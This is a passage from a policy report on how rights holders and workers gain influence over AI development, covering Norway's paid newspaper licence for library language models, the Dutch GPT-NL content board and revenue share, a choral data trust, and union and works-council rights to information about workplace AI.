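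That could matter when they reconsider the price. The May models came with matching versions trained without the licensed material, so anyone could compare them. The model card for the August preview gives detailed word counts but no test scores, so it can't show whether newspaper text improves a model that starts from Gemma 4 as much as it improved the Mímir model trained from scratch. In May the National Library of Norway wrote that it expected larger differences only after proper pre-training on the licensed text. A comparison run could settle the question before September 2027. The publishers have good reason to ask for one, though it might also show that the library needs them less than the Mímir results suggested.

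### A free licence with a few bans

The parties attached a licence for the models' users to their agreement. This licence, the National Library of Norway's *NB-License* (June 2026), adapts Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence. Anyone may use, modify and sell the models without paying. But users may not intentionally recreate the training text, or use the names of the library or the newspapers to promote a product without permission. They also may not offer the public a service whose primary purpose is to replace access to the licensed newspapers. Anyone who passes on a modified model must impose the same restrictions on the next user. Modified models include new ones trained on the original model's output to perform similarly. The library says the licence does not meet the standard definition of open source because of these restrictions.

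The ban on replacement services is directed at businesses whose summaries, restatements or copies remove the need to visit the newspaper, according to the National Library of Norway's *FAQ on the model license* (2026). A general assistant that sometimes summarises the news would probably be allowed, since that is not its primary purpose. Yet publishers may well lose more readers to general assistants than to services designed to replace newspapers. The June version of the FAQ also has a blank space in place of the link to the list of protected newspapers, which a cautious developer would want to check.

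Publishers secured an exemption from the ban for newspapers and newspaper groups that are covered by the agreement and have not withdrawn. On a plain reading, one newspaper could use a Borealis model to summarise a rival's articles without breaking that clause, though copyright law would still apply. The exemption gives publishers a small reason to stay in the agreement.

The library must follow up breaches, warn the user, cancel the licence if the warning fails, and keep Kopinor informed. Rights holders can also act themselves, with the library's help in finding documents. Enforcement may be difficult. Anyone can download the models and run them on their own computers, so the library may learn of a breach only when somebody notices the resulting service. A user who loses the licence also keeps the right to use the Google model on which Borealis is built.

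On 10 August 2026, the library launched the first models whose pre-training included newspaper text, according to Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser*. The ministers of culture and digitalisation attended. Sigma2, which supplied the computing power, said their overall message was that development must not come at the expense of rights holders.

### How the newspapers and journalists divided the money

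Kopinor paid Norwegian rights holders NOK 263 million in September 2026, its largest payment ever. The NOK 45 million for training was about a sixth of the total, according to Digi.no's *Rekordutbetaling til norske forfattere og utgivere*. The rest came mainly from schools, universities and other organisations that pay to copy books and newspapers.

In November MBL and the journalists' union announced that publishers would keep half of the money and journalists would get the other half. Greger reports that the parties first set aside sums for freelancers and for the news agency NTB, and then divide the rest among the newspapers. Within each newspaper, the journalists who write text share equally, whether or not they belong to the union. Those who work only with pictures or video get nothing, because the library trains only on text.

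A typical journalist will receive a modest NOK 2,000 to 4,000, and a few at small newspapers may get close to NOK 10,000. Aftenposten, one of the country's largest newspapers, was due to get about NOK 450,000, but will share it among far more people. The union's leader, Dag Idar Tryggestad, said that paying by individual contribution would have required administrative staff and used up millions from the fund. Neither organisation would tell the magazine how much each company received, so outsiders can't check how the money was divided between newspapers.

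Tryggestad cared more about the principle, and called it historic that journalism was recognized as having this value. Editors at specialist magazines might disagree, since the agreement excludes the trade press and niche media and pays them nothing.

### Sámi rights holders

The parties wrote in the preamble that the models would build on Norwegian and Sámi language, history and culture. None of the 23 organisations named in the agreement is Sámi, although Sámi publishers and newspapers have their own association, Sámi Lágádus- ja Aviisasearvi.

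Any representation was therefore indirect. Kopinor has a standing arrangement with Sámikopiija, which manages the rights of Sámi authors and publishers, and paid it NOK 2.9 million in 2025 under other licences. Neither the newspaper agreement nor Kopinor's annual report mentions a role for Sámikopiija in the talks or a share of the NOK 45 million for its members. An extended collective licence could still cover Sámi newspapers, making their work available to the library without giving them a say in the terms.

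The agreement supplied very little Sámi text. Of the 3.54 billion words of newspaper material in the August preview, about 82,000 were in Sámi languages. The whole training collection had about 50 million Sámi words, mostly from the web and from collections built for language technology. The government wants Sámi models, but the scheme it funded pays for newspapers. Sámi writers whose text reached the library by another route get nothing from it.

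### A book agreement without money

Negotiations over books took longer but finished during 2026, as the fiction writers' union, Den norske Forfatterforening, had expected in its *Årsmelding 2025-2026* (2026). Only the funding was missing.

The government's 2027 budget proposal, presented on 7 October 2026, included the newspapers' second payment but nothing for books. A week later the heads of Kopinor, the publishers' association and the non-fiction writers' association protested in Kopinor's *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026). The title means "Half done is not well done, Lubna!" and refers to the culture minister, Lubna Jaffery. They wrote that the book agreement was fully negotiated but could not take effect without funding. Parliament can still change the proposal before it adopts the budget in December.

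They argued that books complement newspapers because they contain long connected texts, complex reasoning and specialist knowledge. They also said Mímir had established that Norwegian newspapers and books improve language models. That is true of the two together, but in the experiments, non-fiction books added almost nothing to a model that already had the newspapers, and fiction lowered the average score. An official looking for savings could have used the same report to argue for licensing only newspapers. There is no evidence that anyone in the government did so, and the money may have gone elsewhere.

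Without an agreement in force, the library has no licence to release models trained on authors' protected books, so authors still have a licence to sell. The fiction writers' union has also asked for annual funding, under the Arts Council, to protect Norwegian language and artists from the effects of generative AI. That funding also depends on the state budget.

### Where the terms came from

Copyright gave the rights holders their basic bargaining position. The library could run the Mímir experiments under an existing rule for research, but it wanted to publish models that companies could use, and the government had told it to do so within copyright law. Newspaper publishers would have had rights to license even if they had never attended a meeting.

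The licensing arrangements also predated Mímir. Since 2009 Kopinor and the library have had agreements for Bokhylla ("the bookshelf"), an online service that now shows about 400,000 copyrighted Norwegian books to readers in Norway. Rights holders can demand the removal of a book, and some have. In 2025 the library paid Kopinor a total of NOK 25.7 million, before any payment for newspapers. The newspaper agreement applied terms both sides already knew, collective payment and a right to withdraw, to training.

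Who was paid depended on state funding. The book organisations had the same copyright protection and negotiator as the newspapers, authors had observed the same experiments, and the organisations also reached agreed terms. But the library they negotiated with could not commit the money, and observing its work gave them no influence over the budget. By October the ministry had not found the money.

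The experiments themselves probably mattered, since the parties wrote in the agreement that they had reached terms on the basis of Mímir's findings. The government would have had little reason to pay for the newspapers if they had made no difference to the models.

It is harder to find an effect of the observation. The library published the results in 2024, so a publisher could have cited them without following the work. The meetings may have led the organisations to trust the figures, and they introduced people who would later negotiate, but no published account traces any clause to the meetings. Several of the most valuable terms concern matters that the experiments did not measure and that the publishers already knew more about than the library did, such as whether readers would give up a newspaper for a chatbot and how quickly news loses its value.

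## What changes when data suppliers hold a formal seat during development?

In the Dutch project GPT-NL, suppliers of training text sign a contract and may then join a "content board" while the developers build the model. There is no published account of the board changing a decision. The suppliers had their clearest effect when bargaining before they signed. Newspaper publishers raised concerns, and the developers added barriers against extracting articles from the model.

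GPT-NL is a language model for Dutch and English, trained from scratch by the research organisation TNO, the Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI) and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes. They began in 2023 with €13.5 million of public money. Dutch suppliers accepted a share of future income before anyone knew how good the model would be, whereas Norwegian rights holders agreed a price after following experiments on the value of their text.

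### Signing first

A supplier joins in three steps, according to the trade magazine Computable. The two sides first settle the licence terms, under which the supplier keeps ownership of its data. They then meet and sign a "content contributor agreement", and the supplier sends its text through a secure link so that the developers can remove personal data. In a closing conversation, the supplier can choose to join the content board, but by then it has already signed, so the seat can't help it decide whether to do so.

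TNO's progress report *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026) describes joint sessions held beforehand, where the project team told libraries, universities, media companies and heritage institutions why it was building the model and what would happen to their data. These suppliers could question the plans and hear each other's views, but the team had no results to show them. TNO says the same rules apply to every licence agreement and that it publishes them, so a small archive can compare its offer with what others accepted.

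The developers accept text only from a supplier that owns the rights or has a licence from the owner. SURF had asked university libraries for material from their repositories, the online collections of theses and articles. At a meeting in 2025, the library directors concluded that they could not formally approve because they did not own the rights, but that they had "no objection" to the use of articles under two open licences.

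The copyright working group of the libraries' consortium, UKB (2025), found this contradictory. It pointed out that students own the copyright in their theses, and that doctoral candidates or their publishers own it in dissertations. No university had told students that they could opt out of AI training or given them a way to do so. The group advised the libraries not to consent to anything except public-domain material, and urged them to withdraw their "no objection" to articles under CC BY, a licence that requires crediting the author, which language models seldom do.

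The group dated its advice 16 December 2025. Pre-training had ended the day before, according to the project's own slides, GPT-NL (2026). The advice came too late to influence the first version, but it could still keep theses out of a later one. It also matters who signs. If the libraries had agreed, thousands of graduates would have become suppliers without hearing about it, and the libraries, rather than the graduates, would have been entitled to a seat.

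### The newspapers join

The largest contract came in July 2025. In TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025), the developers and the publishers' association NDP Nieuwsmedia announced that NDP's members would supply articles from more than 30 national and regional news titles. The news agency ANP also joined. Together they provided over 20 billion tokens, which TNO expected to double the amount of high-quality Dutch text.

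However, most of the training data was not Dutch. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), which describes the part that the developers can share, lists 36 billion Dutch tokens, 207 billion English tokens and 232 billion tokens of computer code, plus some German and Danish. The total was about 540 billion tokens, according to the project's slides. The news archives therefore made up around 4 per cent of all the training data, but more than a third of the Dutch data.

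Pre-training began on 16 June, a month before the announcement, so it is unclear whether the publishers signed before training. TNO does not say when they signed or when their articles were added to the training data. The publishers may have signed before June, or the developers may have added the archives during training, since they went over the data three times. Either way, the publishers signed before there was a finished model they could test.

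The publishers worried about what would happen to their articles once a model had been trained on them. TNO calls these concerns justified and says they led to extra measures to stop anyone from extracting licensed material by technical means. The progress report does not explain how the measures work, so an outsider can't judge how well they protect the articles. Even so, the publishers obtained a documented change to the system while they could still have walked away.

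Money may not have been their main reason for signing. Heijdendael, an NDP representative, told the technology site IO+ that the association's members spend €400 million a year on journalists' salaries and feared that technology companies would replace them as providers of news. No plausible payment from a small public model would offset that. A precedent for asking permission could matter more to them, and NDP's chair, Rien van Beemen, used the word "precedent" when the agreement was announced.

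### What the content board may decide

Descriptions of the board range from a discussion group to a supervisor. Computable says members can help think about the future of GPT-NL. On its current project page, *GPT-NL*, the developer TNO promises suppliers and rights holders "a voice". An older page from TNO's venture arm says the board exists to safeguard copyright holders' interests and rights. The Dutch security network Security Delta goes furthest, crediting the board with "oversight" that ensures fair agreements with creators.

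None of these accounts mentions a vote, a veto or a duty to answer the board's advice, or any power to reject a data source, set the price of a licence or delay a release. TNO writes that it had to set up a governance structure for the board, so rules presumably exist, but its progress report does not describe them. On the published evidence, a supplier with a seat has an observer role and is invited to comment. A supplier that wanted an influence role would need to have it written into the contract.

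The national library, the KB, is the only member that can be identified with certainty. It has sat on the board since 2024, well before training began. It supplied public-domain Dutch texts and says it received a say in the model's development and future in return. Other early suppliers include the Dutch central bank, the legal consultancy ICTRecht and the Utrecht archives, but each supplier decides whether to join the board, so they may not be members. It is also unclear from TNO's accounts whether NDP or any of its newspapers took a seat. Lokke Moerel, a law professor who advises the project, says in the progress report that people in other European countries often ask what role the publishers have in its governance, but she does not give the answer.

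The KB is an unusual representative of rights holders. It wants creators to receive fair compensation, but the texts it supplied are free of copyright, so it has no payment of its own to protect. It is also one of the organisations testing the model. It may give the developers well-informed advice about old newspapers and search, but it has less reason than a freelance journalist to argue about how the income is divided.

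No account mentions a data source, filter or licence term that changed on the board's advice, though the board could have advised on many decisions. In *GPT-NL* (2026), an article by the Dutch privacy organisation Privacy First, the team describes removing email addresses and telephone numbers, writing filters for information about public figures, and correcting filters that had removed too much. The team says it worked on such questions with experts and regulators, but does not mention the content board.

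### Half of the licence income

GPT-NL's developers estimated that buying licences in advance would cost millions of euros, which they could not afford. Instead, they promised data owners 50 per cent of the revenue from the commercial licence, according to their slide deck, *GPT-NL* (Marketing OGZ, 2025). The other half can only be used to continue GPT-NL. Suppliers can take their share as money or put it towards access to the model.

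Suppose, for example, that 20 companies each pay €50,000 a year for a licence. That brings in €1 million, of which €500,000 goes to the data owners. A publisher entitled to a tenth of this receives €50,000, just enough to pay for a licence of its own. If only two companies sign up, the owners divide €50,000 and the same publisher gets €5,000. (The prices and the publisher's share are invented. TNO had not set a price for the wider market when the pilots began.)

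A revenue share lets both sides avoid agreeing on what the text is worth, which was the hard question in Norway, by moving the risk to the suppliers. They have already handed over their archives, and their income now depends on sales they do not control. To match the Norwegian newspapers' fixed NOK 45 million a year (roughly €4 million), GPT-NL would have to earn about €8 million a year from commercial licences, well over half of the project's starting budget.

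The developers plan to give researchers free access, so some of the expected users will add nothing to the fund. The public subsidy also limits what other users pay. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) reports that the subsidy's conditions require the developers to base their charges on recovering running costs. Because they also give away half the licence income, the developers have little room to pay their suppliers well.

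The suppliers also lack a measurement that the Norwegians had. The project's slides and progress report contain no comparison of models trained with and without the news archives. A full-scale comparison would have taken a lot of computing, since a single pass through the data took about six weeks on 88 graphics processors, or about 95,000 GPU-hours. A comparison using smaller models would have needed far less. The results would not have changed the 50 per cent, but they could have helped the suppliers decide how to divide it or what to ask for in the next contract.

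### Leaving a trained model

The developers first planned to let suppliers join and leave at any time. They dropped this plan because they could not keep retraining the model for individual requests, or make sure each time that every customer had moved to the latest version. According to TNO, when a supplier leaves now, either the developers take steps to keep its content from reappearing in the model's output, or the supplier continues to receive payment for as long as its content is in the model, until a new version replaces it.

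If a publisher leaves in January 2027 and the next version appears in January 2029, the second option gives it two more years of payments. These could be large or negligible, depending on sales. During those years, its articles continue to shape what the model writes. TNO does not say who chooses between the two options. That matters a lot to a publisher that objects to the use itself and would gladly forgo the money.

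The developer also decides when the next version comes out. In February 2026 the team was still exploring a successor and had put off collecting data for it. A long delay would extend the payments to suppliers, but also the use of their text. TNO says in its report that it does not want suppliers to feel unable to leave. The rule lets them stop contributing, although the articles they have already supplied remain in use for now.

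GPT-NL has one practical advantage here over a model that anyone can download. TNO releases the weights under a controlled licence, so it knows who has them and can tell users when a supplier has opted out. The developers can also ask customers to replace the old version when a new one is released.

### Who the licences leave out

Keller (2026) makes the most detailed criticism so far in *GPT-NL respects copyright*, a two-part article from June 2026 that the think tank Open Future also published. Keller argues that licensing can pay only those who hold exclusive rights and have the power to negotiate. In practice these are large, organised rights holders such as the news publishers, while individual creators have no realistic way to negotiate a licence.

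Authors whose work is in the publishers' archives may have the same problem. Keller reports that the Auteursbond, the Dutch authors' union, complains that it is still unclear whether and how these journalists and other writers will be paid under the NDP agreement. Half of the revenue goes to the "owners of the data", and for a newspaper article that may well be the publisher. In Norway, publishers and the journalists' union split the money evenly. Without such a rule, Dutch freelancers depend on what the publisher decides, and they have no board seat from which to object.

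Keller proposes a levy on the revenue from all commercial use of models trained on publicly available information. Rights holders could no longer refuse training but would gain a right to payment, including from the large companies that would never sign a contract like GPT-NL's. The levy could also support libraries, open projects and others who have nothing to license. He notes that GPT-NL already has a common fund and a formula for dividing it according to use, as a levy would, but the fund's income comes from a single model.

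A levy would reach many more people, but they would give up the power to refuse to sign, which proved useful in the Dutch case. The publishers there could ask for protection against extraction because the developers needed their signature. Under a levy, a developer could train on the articles anyway, and the publishers would have to get that protection from the legislature. Keller would let rights holders keep the power to license works that a finished model looks up while answering, where he thinks they have more leverage. That helps a newspaper with today's news more than an author whose old novel is in the training data.

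### What the model gives up

Keller also thinks the licensing policy has made the model worse. GPT-NL's developers ask rights holders for permission instead of relying on the European exception for text and data mining, which allows mining unless rights holders opt out. Keller says the project therefore does without the open web and Wikipedia, which cover a wider range of subjects and styles than newspapers and government records.

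Edwin Rijgersberg, who led the NFI's part of the project until September 2025, takes his evidence from GPT-NL's results, which TNO published in a technical document late that year. He compared them with scores for three other models, none of them built specifically for Dutch. On each of four Dutch tests, at least two of the three did better than GPT-NL. On factual knowledge, GPT-NL scored barely above random guessing. Two of the other models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, date from 2022 and 2023.

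Keller then added the Swiss model Apertus, whose developers used web text but removed sites that had opted out. The version he chose has 8 billion parameters, compared with GPT-NL's 26 billion, but it scored higher on all four tests. It scored 41.46 on factual knowledge, about the same as GPT-3.5.

The comparison shows that GPT-NL was weak at that stage, but not how much of the weakness comes from asking permission. Keller acknowledges that the two models differ in other ways and that the scores date from before GPT-NL's instruction training. One obvious difference is that Apertus's developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, while GPT-NL's used about 1.8 trillion. Part of that gap comes from the refusal to use more web text, and part from a small budget.

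He also overstates how strictly the project avoids the web. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* includes curated material from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The developers evidently accepted some web text after checking it, but turned down most of what the legal exception might have allowed.

How much the law allows is in dispute. UKB's working group notes that a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case about song lyrics. The court held that a model that had memorised the lyrics infringed copyright, and that the exception for text and data mining did not cover this. The ruling was still open to appeal when the group wrote. If higher courts agree, a developer that relied on the exception could face claims that GPT-NL has avoided. GPT-NL's caution reduces its performance but also lowers the risk of such claims, and some of its customers, such as ministries and banks, may be willing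 to pay for that.

### A model still in its pilots

The team has not answered Keller point by point, but it explained its general position to Privacy First in September 2026. It said that GPT-NL is not meant to compete with the largest international models and is strongest in specialised uses, for organisations that want control over their data. It conceded that more data often means better performance and that dropping its principles had sometimes looked attractive. It said that being part of TNO left it room to make choices that were not purely commercial.

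That is a reasonable defence of the model's purpose, but it doesn't help suppliers much, since their payment depends on commercial licences. The product manager, Saskia Lensink, has been blunt about needing users. According to IO+, she told an audience that there is little value in a European alternative that fails to meet real needs.

Tests of those needs began in February 2026 with a beta version. The interior ministry is paying for three pilots that compare GPT-NL with existing tools or try to improve them. The tools are a chatbot that nearly 30 municipalities use, an assistant for writing clearer government letters, and a search assistant for public services. The NFI is adapting the model to sort forensic evidence, and TNO is trying it on its own confidential documents. None of these first participants came from the open market, as Computer Weekly observes, and two of them built the model.

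The developers hoped to have ten participants by the spring. In June, as the KB was starting its own study, it named only three others: the interior ministry, TNO and the NFI. The KB ran the model on material more than 140 years old to see whether it could help readers search the library's historical collection. The KB expected a public version at the end of the year, but the developers had earlier said autumn.

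In the technical results that Keller discusses, GPT-NL did very badly at summarising, one of the tasks the team designed it for. The team has since claimed that GPT-NL summarises better than GPT-3 and the American OLMo 2. Further training or a different test could explain the conflict. Suppliers have a direct interest in knowing the reason, because a company is unlikely to buy a tool that summarises poorly.

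In November at least one supplier, the large newspaper publisher and NDP member DPG Media, was testing GPT-NL in its own newsroom to see whether it could support journalists without compromising their standards or tone of voice. The publisher can probably learn more about what the contract is worth from a test like this than from a seat on the board, but the test comes more than a year after the publishers handed over their archives.

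### Singers who govern their own recordings

The artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst worked with the Serpentine gallery in London on *The Call*, an exhibition that opened in October 2024. They recorded 15 choirs across the UK singing from a songbook that the artists had written to produce good training data for AI models of choral singing. The artists and the gallery also set up a choral data trust, through which the singers were to govern the recordings together. A trustee would deal on the singers' behalf with anyone who wanted to use the recordings.

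GPT-NL's developers hold the text and invite suppliers onto a board the developers run. Under a trust, a developer has to approach the contributors, who can refuse or set conditions each time, so they don't have to rely on being heard at a developer's board meeting. Their control has the same limit as a Dutch publisher's, though, because refusing the next request does not remove their voices from a model already trained.

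The choirs also had an easier task than a newspaper would. They made the recordings for training, so the singers could know about that use beforehand, and choirs already have regular meetings where they can discuss a request. A news archive covers decades of work by thousands of people, many of whom have left or died. Publishers are harder to replace, though, because a developer who dislikes the choirs' conditions can hire other singers but has to deal with the publishers to get 25 years of Dutch news.

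## What have unions been shown before bargaining over AI at work?

Employers have usually briefed unions on their plans for AI or told them that a tool was coming, and have only occasionally shown them a trial. The fullest access came in the 1980s, when Nordic print workers helped design software for laying out newspapers. The clearest recent success was at the American news company Politico, where the union had seen nothing in advance and won by enforcing a contract clause that required notice.

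Suppose a hospital plans to use AI to draft nurses' rotas. A union that watches the developer build the system can ask which past rotas it is trained on, and object if part-time nurses got the worst shifts in them. If the union first sees the system in a workplace trial, it can see how the system affects nurses on one ward, but the developer has already settled the basic design. If the union only gets notice before deployment, it knows just when the system will arrive and roughly what it will do. These three kinds of access leave the nurses in very different bargaining positions, though all of them could be described as giving nurses a voice in AI.

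A union normally negotiates with an employer that bought its AI from a supplier and may know little about how it was made. The Norwegian publishers, by contrast, dealt with the library that trained the models.

### Norway's metalworkers and the data agreement

In the early 1970s, the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union worked with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard and his colleague Olav Terje Bergo to study planning, control and data processing from the employees' point of view. *The Trade Unions* (Nygaard and Bergo, 1975) describes the study as the first major research project in Norway that a union had conducted without the employers, though unions and employers had been running joint projects for some time. The research was also close to the shop floor. The early Scandinavian projects began in four Norwegian and Swedish metal factories, according to Stewart-Halevy's *News from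 Nowhere*.

The union worked alone, so it could choose its own questions, which it could not have done as the junior partner in a joint study. But knowing about existing systems did not give it the right to see what an employer planned next. That right came in 1975, when the Norwegian union confederation and the employers' federation signed a national agreement on computer-based systems. The agreement required employers to inform employees about the systems they planned and gave workers the right to elect data stewards, union representatives who specialised in following these systems.

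The data stewards were in addition to the ordinary shop stewards. By 1978 a workplace with 200 workers could elect six ordinary stewards, who already dealt with wages, working hours and grievances. A separate data steward had time to learn about computers, and management had a fixed person to inform.

According to the newspaper report *Agreements on new technology 'still few'*, Nygaard said in 1980 that technology agreements of this kind gave employees the right to information about the systems employers were introducing, the right to retraining, and the right to participate in developing the systems. The right to information only meant notice, but the right to participate could let a union see a system being built if the employer was developing it in-house or had some influence over the supplier. A field officer of the Insurance Workers' Union said that New Zealand had few such agreements.

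The Norwegian arrangement was still in place more than 40 years later, when the 2018–2021 Basic Agreement, which sets the general rules between Norwegian unions and employers, included a supplementary agreement on technology and computer systems. A Norwegian union that wants to discuss a language model can therefore use an existing procedure.

### Print workers help to design their tools

The UTOPIA project went further than the data agreement because workers took part in the design. The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union started it in 1981, as newspapers were moving from manual typesetting and layout to computers. According to Bauhaus Dessau's account of the project, the union wanted to steer the new tools towards protecting and improving skilled work. Researchers from Sweden and Denmark worked with graphic workers at two newspapers, the Swedish *Aftonbladet* and the Danish *Information*. Liber,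 a Swedish state-owned company developing its own system for text and images, provided technical support.

Designers and workers tried out future layout work with mock-ups, some made of cardboard. A typographer could show, without reading code, that a screen was too small for judging a page or that a step was missing. Changes were also easy to make at this stage because nobody had written the software yet.

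Most union members did not take part in the project directly. The union's affiliates represented about 120,000 skilled workers across five countries, so they also appointed a reference group from Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden to follow the work. The few members who handled the mock-ups had real influence over the design, while the reference group was closer to an observer.

The method was the most lasting part of UTOPIA. In *Co-operative Design*, Bødker and Ehn, who both worked on the project, call the method its "secondary result" and say it has had great impact on IT design. They are judging their own work, but early sessions with users and cheap prototypes are now ordinary practice. The political part is harder to carry over. In *Scandinavian Design*, Ehn traces the Scandinavian projects to a strong commitment to industrial democracy, but a company can use cardboard prototypes without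 that commitment or a union.

The method is also harder to apply to language models, because a mock-up can show a typographer where the buttons will be but not what a model will write after training on billions of words. To give workers a comparable view, a developer would have to show them output from checkpoints and comparison runs.

### What a German works council can demand

A German works council is a body elected by a workplace's employees, whether or not they belong to a union. Its powers come from the Works Constitution Act, which parliament amended in 2021 to mention AI explicitly. Suppose an insurer wants its 600 claims handlers to use an AI assistant that drafts letters to customers.

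When the insurer plans working procedures that involve AI, section 90 first requires it to inform the works council in good time and provide the necessary documents. It must then discuss the effects on employees early enough to take the council's suggestions into account. The council cannot block the plan at this stage.

The council can bring in an outside expert at the insurer's expense. For most subjects it must first show that it needs one, and the employer can dispute this. Since 2021, section 80 has treated an expert as necessary whenever the council must assess the introduction or use of AI. The two sides still have to agree on the person, the task and the fee, so a reluctant employer can delay the process. The council can ask for a statistician, the kind of help the Norwegian writers' organisations apparently lacked when they followed Mímir.

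Co-determination, under which the employer needs the council's agreement, is the strongest right. Section 87 grants it over technical systems designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Germany's Federal Labour Court applies this to any system capable of monitoring, whatever the employer intends. An assistant that records which handler accepted which draft, and when, would qualify. If the talks fail, either side can go to a conciliation board, which has equal numbers from both sides and a neutral chair. The board's decision replaces the agreement, so the council can delay the assistant for months but cannot block it permanently.

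A works council's legal position on AI tools can depend heavily on who holds the data about their use. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting its staff use ChatGPT. The employees used private accounts in a web browser, so the employer could not see their activity. The council would have had a much better case if the company had bought accounts and received usage reports.

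### From a trial to final terms

Neither the duty to inform nor the right to an expert guarantees the council a trial, but the council can ask for one as a condition of its agreement. The insurer has reason to accept because a limited test is quicker to negotiate than a permanent deal. The rest of this example, also invented, shows what a pilot agreement can add to a briefing.

The two sides agree that 40 volunteers will use the assistant for 12 weeks. Managers may not see figures for individuals, and the insurer must switch the assistant off at the end unless both sides sign again. The assistant drafts 5,000 letters and saves the volunteers an average of four minutes on each. The volunteers find factual errors in 300 of the letters, or 6 per cent.

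The council can now estimate the effect on jobs. Saving four minutes on each of 5,000 letters comes to about 333 hours. If all 600 handlers saved time at the same rate, the insurer would save 5,000 hours every 12 weeks, which is the work of about ten full-time employees. The estimate is probably too high, since volunteers tend to be keener and quicker with new software than their colleagues. But it is a much better basis for talks than a sales presentation, and far less frightening than a rumour that half the department will lose their jobs.

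The trial also reveals a problem nobody had raised. The assistant's logs record each handler's name and how long they spend checking a draft, so a manager could rank handlers by speed and push them to check less carefully. In the final agreement, the insurer promises to remove names from the logs after 30 days and to leave handlers two of the four saved minutes for checking. It also promises that for two years nobody will lose their job because of the assistant. Both sides will review the terms after one year.

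The council could insist on rules for the logs, because monitoring is subject to co-determination. It could not insist on the job guarantee in the same way, but the insurer might grant it to avoid months before a conciliation board over the logs. The switch-off clause also matters, because without it the council would be negotiating over a tool that 40 colleagues already relied on.

### The European duty to inform

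The European Union's AI Act contains a much weaker right than German law. Under Article 26(7), before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace, an employer must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers that those workers will be subject to it. High-risk systems include those for hiring, promotion, dismissal and monitoring performance. The insurer's letter-writing assistant might fall outside the duty unless managers also used it to evaluate staff. The article gives representatives no right to try the system, bring in an expert or have their questions answered.

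The Act originally required employers to comply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems used in employment. On that timetable, a union in a country that grants few information rights would still be waiting for the rules to apply at the end of 2026. German works councils can use their national rights in the meantime, because these do not depend on the Act.

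### Microsoft's sessions with the unions

American unions have no general equivalent of these rights, so their access depends largely on contracts and on what companies offer. In December 2023 Microsoft and the AFL-CIO, a federation of 60 unions with 12.5 million members, announced what they called the first partnership on AI between a technology company and a labour organisation. Microsoft (2023) promised learning sessions with its AI experts, joint work on policy, and summits where workers and union leaders would meet its product developers. It also promised to stay neutral if workers tried to form unions.

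The summits sound like a chance to see products under development, since their stated aim was to "co-design" technology. It is hard to tell how far they achieved this. GeekWire reported that the two-day summit at Microsoft's headquarters in 2024 was closed to the press and public. Union leaders attended on behalf of teachers, nurses, electricians, entertainment workers and others. Asked how workers' feedback would influence products, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, cited work with the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) on automating small tasks, such as turning Word documents into slides.

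That is useful to teachers, but it shows little about what unions could change if they disliked a product. Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, said no disagreements had come up yet and that the two sides were only getting started. Published accounts describe the unions receiving briefings and a chance to comment, but none describes them following the training of a particular model.

Microsoft had its own reasons for being friendly to unions. GeekWire notes that it changed its approach to them while seeking regulators' approval to buy the games company Activision Blizzard for $68.7 billion. Its promise of neutrality still has some value. More than 2,000 of its video game workers have joined the Communications Workers of America (CWA) under a neutrality agreement, according to Speed Matters' *ZeniMax Workers United-CWA members ratify historic first contract*. However, the CWA negotiated that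 agreement, which was the model for the AFL-CIO's, before the AI partnership existed.

The game workers also won the firmest AI terms at Microsoft. CWA's *ZeniMax Workers Reach Agreement with Microsoft on Contractors and AI* reports a tentative agreement at ZeniMax, a games company that Microsoft owns. Under the agreement, ZeniMax must give notice when AI may affect union members' work, and bargain over the effects if the union asks. It also committed to using AI in ways that help workers without harming them. The members reached this agreement within days of the partnership's announcement and before its learning sessions began, so those sessions can't explain the terms.

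The ZeniMax members ratified their full contract in June 2025, about 18 months later. Workers at Blizzard then got a three-year contract covering just over 60 people. CWA District 2-13's *Nothing Stops a Blizzard* describes it as including stronger rules on the use of AI. These workers can enforce a notice clause, even though it doesn't show them how Microsoft trains a model. A union leader who hears something worrying at a summit can only raise it again at the next one.

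### The teachers' standard

Teachers later obtained enforceable terms from Microsoft. In September 2026, the AFT, its New York affiliate and the company announced a privacy and safety standard for AI in schools, after what the AFT calls months of intense negotiations. K-12 Dive reported that Microsoft may not sell student or educator data, use it for advertising or train AI models on it. Schools control how long the company keeps the data and when the company deletes it.

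The union negotiated terms that school districts can use. Under the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), any district may ask a signatory to apply the same principles to the district's own contract. Districts could add them from 1 November without renegotiating the rest. If the company breaks the rules, a district that has signed on can cancel its contract and seek damages, according to Fortune (2026). A teacher who thinks Microsoft has misused classroom data will therefore need the district, as their employer, to act.

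The academy is a training programme that the AFT launched in 2025 with $23 million from technology companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The union had worked with Microsoft for some time before it negotiated, and probably knew more about Microsoft's products than an outsider would. But no published account connects a term of the standard to something the union saw at a summit or in the academy. Anthropic and OpenAI had the same relationship with the union but had not signed by September, when Education Week (2026) reported that talks with both were continuing. Anthropic said it had been working with the union on the standard.

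Most of the terms protect teachers and pupils from the supplier. Teachers still have to settle with the district whether it may use AI to enlarge classes or evaluate staff.

### The Writers Guild's confidential meetings

Hollywood's writers won regular briefings on AI after their 2023 strike. When the strike began that May, five months after ChatGPT's release, the studios thought it too early to negotiate over AI and wanted to wait until 2026, according to Fortune (2023). The contract that ended the strike instead required each company to meet the Writers Guild of America at least twice a year, if the guild asked. The Authors Guild, a separate writers' organisation, says the meetings cover how a company uses and plans to use generative AI in developing and producing films and series. The meetings are subject to confidentiality agreements.

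A studio's "intended use" could include a trial or a tool it is building, so the guild may have seen either, but it has published only a general conclusion. In 2025 its magazine, *Written By*, reported that the guild had met individually with every major studio and had seen no evidence that they were using AI to generate written material or assigning writers to work with such material.

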